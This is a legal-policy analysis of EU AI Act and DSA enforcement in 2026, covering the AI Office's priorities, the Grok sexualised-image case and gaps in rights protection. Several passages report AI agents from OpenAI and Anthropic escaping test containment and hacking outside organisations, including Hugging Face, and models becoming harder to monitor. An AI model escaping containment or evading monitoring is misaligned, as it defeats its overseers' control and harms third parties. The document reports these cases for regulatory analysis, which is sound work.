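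Not every provider received these questions, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. Virkkunen did not name the recipients. In Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, says MLex later reported that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Meta's inclusion would show that the Office also scrutinises companies that refuse to sign the Code.

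The AI Office sent a separate set of questions on copyright to more than 30 companies. Many developers had published only a sketchy summary of their training data, or none. Article 17 of the Charter protects intellectual property, so the Office's widest action so far did concern a Charter right. But the copyright duty comes from Article 53 of the AI Act, applies to nearly every provider of a general-purpose model and is unrelated to systemic risk. It is also much easier to check whether a company has a copyright policy than to make a judgement about discrimination.

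The subjects of the August requests fit safety harms somewhat better than rights harms. Protecting a model from theft is mainly meant to keep it from criminals and hostile states, but outside evaluation and monitoring matter for every systemic risk. An evaluator with good access could test for hiring bias, and a provider that monitors use might notice that thousands of customers rely on its model to reject job applicants. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55. The requests are not public, so one of those questions may have dealt with discrimination.

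Other risks on the compulsory list are missing from the public accounts too.

| Risk | In the Commission's statement? | In the August requests, as described publicly | In the later requests to OpenAI and Anthropic | In the Scientific Panel's discussions of 23 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Partly, through containment | Yes, the main subject | Yes |
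| Cyber offence | Yes | Only the protection of models | Yes, because the agents hacked outsiders | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | Yes | No | No | Yes, together with "socio-technical risks" |
| Threats to fundamental rights | Yes | No | No | Not by name |

Biological weapons and manipulation appear no more often than rights in the AI Office's known requests. The record up to December therefore shows the Office concentrating on the security and control of models, rather than covering all four of the Code's risks and omitting only rights.

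### The OpenAI and Anthropic cases

An agent that had escaped from an OpenAI test environment broke into Hugging Face in July. Anthropic said that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The German news agency dpa-AFX reported the requests on 9 October in *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

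The Commission then asked for further information on every case in which a model had breached its containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment and security as a result, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It also asked about reports that newer frontier models are technically harder to monitor, as Uuk noted in late November.

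On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced proceedings against either company or found that either had broken the Act.

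A break-in can also harm rights. An agent that reads customers' personal data while inside another company's systems interferes with those customers' privacy, whatever it was looking for. The Commission may well be asking about this as part of its question on effects in the EU, but public descriptions of the requests cover only containment, security and risk assessment.

### Does the Act cover tests before release?

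Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service, but it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. Both sets of incidents happened during tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can act on them.

Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it was "a bit of a stretch" to say an agent had been put into service because it escaped. A Commission official replied anonymously that the Office would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

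The comparison explains why someone should be responsible, but it doesn't show that the AI Act makes them responsible. Under the Act, a company places a model on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use in the course of business. OpenAI did not supply anything to Hugging Face. The exception for real-world testing does not fit well either, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial to gather data outside a laboratory, and these companies had meant to keep their agents inside one.

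Bloomberg's sources also said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which looks like a stronger argument. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess dangers that stem from a model's development, and both OpenAI and Anthropic already have such models on the market. The Commission's guidelines also treat further development by the same provider as part of the same model. If the agents ran on a new version of a model already on sale, the Commission could argue that the testing took place after the model's release. If they ran on an entirely new model, the companies would have the better argument.

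Virkkunen said on 9 October that the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, as The News International reported in *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Several members of the European Parliament, including Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, argued that the incidents had exposed gaps in the law. According to Uuk in Jahangir's interview, they were concerned that people and businesses in Europe lack protection when a company's experiments harm them. The gaps they describe are partly about liability for damage, and a fine under Article 101 would not compensate a victim.

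This dispute matters much less for rights harms. A biased model rarely harms job applicants until somebody uses it to choose between them, normally after release. A developer could screen its own applicants with an unreleased model, but in most discrimination cases the testing exemption would not apply. The Commission would still have to show that the risk was specific to high-impact capabilities, which is hardly in doubt when an agent breaks into a well-defended company without being told to, but is less clear when a model discriminates.

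### The Scientific Panel's meetings

The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, before the summer's incidents. It lists their expertise as including capability evaluation, risk assessment methods, technical safeguards, misuse, cyber offence, providers' cybersecurity, emergent systemic risks and the measurement of computing power. The list does not mention discrimination, privacy or law.

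The panel's membership is broader than the list. It includes the legal scholars Michèle Finck and Céline Castets-Renard and the philosopher Judith Simon, who works on the ethics of information technology. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) also describes the panel as having experience of societal impact. Still, people who study dangerous capabilities and model security are prominent on it. Its members include Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped write the Code's Safety and Security chapter. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, has spent much of his career on catastrophic risks.

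On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen about loss of control, the monitoring of models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews, reports that the experts warned that leading companies were investing in ever more powerful models without adequate security and safety practices, and that many incidents might go unreported. They also said that more capable models tend to drift further from what their designers intended.

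The last of these warnings could also apply to rights. A model that was supposed to treat applicants equally but does not has drifted from its design. If that drift grows with capability, it meets the condition in Article 3(65) that often excludes bias. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the panel discussed the warning in those terms.

The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November and suggested what to work on next. It discussed evaluations, cyber risk, weapons, loss of control, and "harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks". The term "socio-technical risks" usually means harms that arise from how people and institutions use a technology, which would include much discrimination, but the Commission has not explained what the term covers here. Members could also propose their own topics, so the panel could take up discrimination if enough of them wanted to.

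### Staff and outside help

In July 2026 the AI safety team had 38 of the AI Office's 145 staff. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the team had more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity" (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the Office's new enforcement tasks, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

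This staffing will make some questions easier for the Office to ask than others. A cybersecurity specialist can tell quickly whether a company's account of a break-in makes sense. But the Office would need people who know discrimination law and the statistics of hiring to judge whether a difference in shortlisting rates is unlawful. Its compliance staff may include some, but the Commission has not published a breakdown of staff by subject.

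The Office also buys expertise. The Commission's 2025 call for tenders on technical assistance for AI safety had six lots. Four covered the risks that the Code makes compulsory, one covered sociotechnical risks, and one was for software to test AI agents. The Commission therefore set aside some money for harms outside the four compulsory risks before enforcement began. Cyber offence has its own lot, but discrimination would have to share the sociotechnical lot with other social harms.

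The AI Office does work on fundamental rights under other parts of the Act. In November it published a draft template, written with help from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, for the assessments that some users of high-risk AI systems, such as public bodies, will have to carry out before using them. But those assessments become compulsory only in December 2027, and the duty falls on the organisation that uses a system, not on the company that made the model.

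### Why safety harms came first

One explanation for the emphasis on safety is the wording of the law. Every signatory of the Code has already accepted that hacking is a systemic risk, so the Office can question these companies about it without first having to argue the point. In a discrimination case, the company's lawyers would first argue that the risk is not "specific to" the model's high-impact capabilities, as the legal definition requires. The Office is a new regulator and has good reason to avoid a first case that it could lose on that definition.

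But the wording affects only the later stages of a case. Under Article 91, the Office can ask any provider of a model with systemic risk how it considered discrimination and why it included or rejected that risk. Asking this would not commit the Office to an interpretation of Article 3(65). The Commission has named threats to fundamental rights among the harms these providers must address, so it could hardly consider the question improper.

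The summer's incidents better explain the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Agents had broken into real organisations, and politicians wanted to know what the Commission was doing about it. It would have been hard to defend the AI Office if it had spent its first autumn on hiring software. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Voss, a German conservative from the same party as the Commission's president, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

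The incidents cannot fully explain the Office's emphasis on safety harms, because much of it predates them. The Code's four risks date from July 2025. The tender, the recruitment of cybersecurity specialists and the choice of panel members all came before the break-in at Hugging Face. The incidents probably determined which companies the Office questioned and when, but the Office was already set up mainly to deal with safety harms.

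Limited staff is the third explanation. If 15 companies have models with systemic risk and the Office examines each company on the four compulsory risks, its roughly 40 safety staff have 60 assessments to review. Adding discrimination would increase the total by a quarter, to 75, and the staff would also have to follow up incidents. Uuk cites a New York Times investigation which found that shortages of staff and money, and fears about Europe's competitiveness, had hampered enforcement.

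A shortage of staff forces the Office to choose what to pursue, but it doesn't determine what the Office chooses. Paired job applications are among the tests that take less work, and a letter asking for a company's reasons takes even less. The shortage matters more when combined with the staff's expertise, since forty people who mostly know about computer security will tend to start with that.

Politics may also have played a part, though no official has given this as a reason. Most of the companies concerned are American, and President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American firms after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law. A case about a break-in with an undisputed victim is easier to defend in Washington than one about how much bias is acceptable.

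The Office's preparation before August seems the most important of these explanations. It followed the Code, and the Code followed a narrow reading of Article 3(65), so the wording of the law did indirectly shape the Office's priorities. If that is right, the emphasis will outlast the cases against OpenAI and Anthropic unless the Office changes whom it hires or the Code's list changes.

### Pressure from outside

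Most public calls on the Office since the summer have been for tougher action on safety. Before enforcement began, researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". Touzet, whose organisation SaferAI was among them, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She favoured concentrating on a few companies because, by her count, only about 35 people worked on enforcement.

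In November, the Future Society, Pour Demain and the French group CeSIA, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to the EU's heads of government. They asked the Commission to follow up its requests by using its other powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. Their examples were about cyberattacks and loss of control, but the argument is at least as strong for discrimination, because a company can declare that there is no systemic risk without having to send the Office any test results.

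Calls for action on rights have been fewer. The clearest is still Lazaro Cabrera's warning that headlines should not drive enforcement. Later, on 16 November, the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, elected her one of its two co-chairs for the next two years, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. The AI Office asked the forum's members to discuss either AI agents or AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as friends or partners. Companions raise questions about manipulation, privacy and the protection of children, so the discussion could put a rights issue on the Office's agenda, although the forum can only advise.

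The Office could follow both Touzet's advice and Lazaro Cabrera's by asking the few leading providers why they left discrimination out. A provider that had carefully compared its models could send the comparison within days, while one that hadn't would have to explain why. If the answer was inadequate, Article 92 would allow the Office to test the model itself.

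## Other EU laws that cover harms to rights

When the chairs of the Code of Practice took discrimination off the compulsory list, they argued that other EU laws were better suited to dealing with many harms to rights. In the winter of 2025 to 2026, people made sexualised images with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. These images are a good test of the chairs' argument because several of those other laws could apply to them.

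Users of X could get Grok to undress a real person in a photograph by sending a short written request. Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women on X in nine days, according to figures from the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, cited in The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of images of child sexual abuse at at least 23,000.

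X at first only warned users that they would face consequences for making illegal content (Yaşar, 2026, *Digital Services Act as AI governance*). By 14 January the company had restricted how Grok's public account edited photographs of real people, but had announced no changes to the chatbot itself or the model behind it.

### The Commission's case against X

On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act (DSA) into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) names three of those risks: the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. The Commission also suspects that X failed to send it a special risk report before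 adding Grok functions that had a critical impact on the platform's risks.

If the Commission proves these failures, X will have breached Articles 34, 35 and 42 of the DSA, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for other breaches, including deceptive design and denying data to researchers.

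Article 34 of the DSA requires a very large platform to assess its own service and its "related systems", a term the DSA does not define. If Grok is a related system of X, X's duties extend to the image model, and X may have to add safeguards there as well as on the platform. Yaşar thinks Grok may well qualify. Users open the chatbot in a tab on X and post its images directly, and when xAI bought X in March 2025, Musk announced that the two companies would combine their data, models and staff. Yaşar's main doubt is that lawmakers wrote the DSA with content from users in mind, not content that a platform's own software produces.

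Vergnolle concludes more firmly that X should have assessed Grok, because it is either part of X's service or a related system. None of X's three annual risk reports assessed it. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on the platform as a "low risk item".

On 3 December 2026, more than ten months after the case opened, Vergnolle still wrote of its outcome as undecided, and there was no public sign of preliminary findings. The people in the pictures have waited a long time, though such waits are not unusual under the DSA. On the same day, the Commission announced preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements, in proceedings it had opened in April 2024 (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The German broadcaster DW, citing the newspaper Handelsblatt, reports that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's office had delayed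 the start of the Grok investigation.

### Why the Commission did not use Article 55

The simplest explanation is that in January 2026 the Commission could open a DSA case at once but could not yet enforce Article 55 of the AI Act.

xAI would have found it awkward to deny that it had such a model, because it had signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which is for providers of models with systemic risk. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed* argues that Grok's reach through X could also justify putting the model in that class, and that xAI's signature committed it to identify risks from child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. AI Forensics places those harms in Appendix 1.4 of the Code, which contains the four compulsory risks. In fact they are among the examples in Appendix 1.1. xAI therefore had to consider them when it looked for systemic risks, but it could still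 conclude that they were not systemic.

xAI could have argued for that conclusion on the grounds that people were already using small "nudification" apps to undress others in photographs, so the risk was not specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Grok was so much worse because anyone could use it in public, on a huge social network, in reply to the victim's own post. Hacker and colleagues call the case "a nearly perfect example" of a systemic risk that comes from combining a model with a platform. A definition based on the model's capabilities handles that kind of risk badly, which is one reason they think the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does.

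Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to ask xAI how it assessed these images. xAI might reply that its model was on the market before August 2025, in which case the Commission's guidelines give it until August 2027 to comply. Whether the model was on the market by then depends on which version made the images.

### Recital 118 and models on large platforms

Recital 118 of the AI Act is meant to save companies from assessing the same risk twice. A model built into a very large platform or search engine comes under the DSA's rules on risk management, so its provider should be presumed to have fulfilled the matching duties of the AI Act. The presumption ends if "significant systemic risks not covered by" the DSA emerge and are identified in the model.

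This affects harms to rights more than harms to safety. The DSA's list of risks includes harms to rights, so a provider can nearly always say that the DSA covers them. A provider would find it much harder to say this about a model escaping its developer's control, and Article 55 would still apply to that danger. In the Grok case, the recital clearly supports applying the DSA.

The presumption has limits. xAI also offers Grok on its own website and app, which are not part of X. It would be strange if putting a model on one platform released the provider from its duties everywhere else. And because the presumption is in a recital, which is part of the Act's preamble, it cannot override Article 55.

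A more serious problem is that the presumption would treat Grok's risk assessment as complete, even though X left Grok out of its DSA reports and nobody had done the assessment. The presumption can sensibly be read as applying only while the platform includes the model in its DSA assessment, but the recital does not make this explicit.

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council extended the idea from models to AI systems. The preamble to their Digital Omnibus on AI calls the DSA's risk assessments, mitigation measures and audits the "first point of entry" for assessing an AI system on a very large platform. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. But the Commission may use information from a case under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If officials obtained internal documents about Grok's safeguards in the DSA case, the AI Office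 would need the company's agreement to use them in its own case.

### The ban on sexual images

Before the amendment, the AI Act had eight prohibitions, and none was aimed at fake nudes. No single EU law specifically banned nudification, as Euronews (2026) explained when lawmakers agreed on the change. The Omnibus added two prohibitions to Article 5, which have applied since 2 December 2026:

- AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent
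- AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, unless national law allows it, for example so that the police can investigate a crime

A provider breaks the ban if its system is intended for this purpose. It also breaks the ban if the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result that users can get without significant technical changes. Possible safeguards include removing sexual images from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or hears about. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

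Grok as it worked in early January 2026 would very probably have broken this ban, because users needed only a photograph and a one-sentence prompt, and X admitted to lapses in the safeguards. However, the ban does not apply to what happened that winter, and even now it would not cover everything people did with Grok.

Realistic pictures of a partly undressed adult fall outside the ban if they show no intimate parts and no sexual activity. Article 5 therefore does not prohibit a fake picture of a colleague in a tiny bikini, however humiliating it is. The ban covers making images but not spreading them. It binds only companies and professional users, because the Act does not count someone who uses a system for private purposes as a "deployer". A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate may be committing a crime under national law but does not breach Article 5.

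*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) shows how much of the problem lies outside large platforms. The researchers searched 200 websites known for deepfake pornography for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members depicted in or associated with such material. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament. Only eight of the 50 appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Another 22 had their names on "gateway" pages, which place links to nudification tools next to a politician's biography or portrait. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover gateway sites and the misuse of models that anyone can download.

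Vergnolle asks whether the EU needed a new prohibition or should have enforced the DSA vigorously. Marco Bassini, a law professor at Tilburg University, told DW that Europe has plenty of provisions on fundamental rights and that the problem is enforcement. Their case is strong for Grok on X, because the DSA already required X to look for these risks before it added the feature. But no EU law required the companies behind Grok's separate app or a small nudification site to prevent the images in advance. Lawmakers also wrote of an "urgent need for an explicit regulatory prohibition", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that existing laws were enough.

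Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has also required labels on deepfakes. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add marks that software can detect. Labelling a nude picture as fake may limit the damage to the reputation of the person shown, but it doesn't reduce their humiliation.

### High-risk rules and their delay

The rules for high-risk systems would not have helped Grok's victims even if they had been in force, because making pictures on a social network is not one of the high-risk uses. They matter more for discrimination, because once they apply, providers of CV-sorting or credit-scoring tools will have to look for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct it. This is the best example of other rules doing what critics want Article 55 to do.

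But the Omnibus postponed these rules by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. It postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Some systems will be exempt for much longer. Under the amended Article 111, the rules cover a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. One lawful sale before that date exempts every later copy of the same type and model. A firm could release a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling it for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. Tools built on general-purpose models may lose the exemption sooner because their makers often replace the underlying model, though it is unclear from the text whether such a replacement is a significant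 design change.

A recruiter might paste 200 CVs into a general-purpose chatbot that was not sold as a hiring tool and ask for the best ten. Under Article 25, an organisation that turns a general system to a high-risk use can become its provider, with all of a provider's duties. The original maker must then normally hand over documentation and explain known weaknesses, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the employer responsible for a model it cannot examine.

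### Data protection and equality law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to both the Grok images and biased hiring. A photograph of a recognisable person is personal data, and a company needs a legal basis to process it. The GDPR also gives people the right to have false data about them corrected, and it restricts decisions that software makes on its own if they seriously affect someone. An employer can often avoid this restriction by having a person approve the software's ranking.

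The GDPR protects less well against large-scale harm. Shultz and colleagues object that the EU's rules take effect only after the damage is done and depend on victims finding and reporting the images. They add that the GDPR, the DSA and the Omnibus set no fixed deadline for removing such images, whereas the United States and the United Kingdom now require removal within 48 hours.

Equality law has a similar weakness in hiring, because a rejected applicant must first suspect that something went wrong, and the law's duties fall mostly on the employer. Its scope is also uneven, since EU directives forbid discrimination based on age, religion, disability and sexual orientation at work but not in services such as credit. A bank's chatbot that steers older customers away from loans may break national law, but not those directives.

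Two changes in the Omnibus could make these laws easier to use. The new Article 4a lets providers of any AI model process sensitive data, such as people's ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. This makes it harder for a company to argue that privacy law prevents it from testing for discrimination. However, the article "does not create any obligation" to test models outside the high-risk rules.

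The amended Article 77 gives national equality and data protection bodies access to the documents that companies keep under the AI Act. They request the documents through the authority that supervises the system, and that authority must obtain them from the company if necessary. Companies will not have to create most of the useful documents for a hiring tool until the high-risk rules apply.

### The AI Office's wider authority over AI systems

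The Omnibus also changed who supervises chatbots. Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office alone now supervises AI systems built on a model from the same company or group, and any AI system that is part of a very large platform or search engine. Grok on X fits both categories. Even when one company made both the model and the system, national authorities still supervise several sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, the courts, and AI provided by police forces and by many financial institutions.

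For these systems, the Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. It can also order a company to preserve documents and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. If a national authority has good grounds to suspect a breach and asks the Office to act, the Office must reply within four months and give reasons if it refuses.

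If Grok generated images that undressed people again in 2027, a victim could complain to the AI Office, and the Office could inspect xAI's premises in the EU and fine the company under Article 5. The Office would not need to establish that the images were a systemic risk. Its wider authority adds little for discrimination for now, because general-purpose chatbots have few duties as AI systems for it to enforce, beyond the prohibitions and the transparency rules.

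### Chatbot harms that no specific duty covers

Nearly every serious harm to rights is unlawful under some general rule. It is more useful to ask whether any rule requires the company behind a chatbot to look for the harm and reduce it before people suffer. In early December 2026, such rules still had several gaps.

| Harm from a general-purpose chatbot | Specific duty on the chatbot's provider | How long the gap lasts |
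|---|---|---|
| Fake nudes of real people | Yes, under Article 5 since 2 December 2026 | Closed, except for images made earlier |
| Sexualised pictures of adults that show no intimate parts | Only under the DSA, if the chatbot is part of a very large platform | No end date |
| Bias when an employer or bank uses the chatbot to select people | None yet | Until 2 December 2027; longer for older systems whose design does not change, and perhaps for chatbots whose terms forbid such uses |
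| Bias in ordinary advice | None outside the DSA | No end date |
| False statements about real people | The GDPR's general duty of accuracy, but no duty to test for such statements | No end date |

The clearest gap in these laws is bias in ordinary advice. Suppose a chatbot tells women to ask for a salary of €50,000 and men with the same experience to ask for €55,000. No employer has discriminated, nobody has made an automated decision about the user, and career advice is not a high-risk use. Each woman sees only her own answer. If a million women followed such advice, their combined loss could be €5 billion a year. Article 55 could require the provider to look for this kind of bias, but only if the risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. That condition may not be met, because a much weaker chatbot could give the same advice.

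The DSA will soon fill part of this gap. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. By January 2027, OpenAI must comply with duties that include assessing and reducing risks to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Vetted outside researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study those risks, which could help them find patterns that no single user can see.

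It is less clear whether the salary advice would count. The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. In many conversations, ChatGPT never searches the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" of the search engine. Much of the Grok case depends on the same phrase, so if the Commission reads it broadly in a decision against X, that would strengthen the argument for including ordinary conversations with ChatGPT. The August decision covered no other chatbot. The provider of a rival chatbot that is neither designated nor built into a very large service would still have no duty to look for biased advice, unless it identified that bias as a systemic risk under Article 55.
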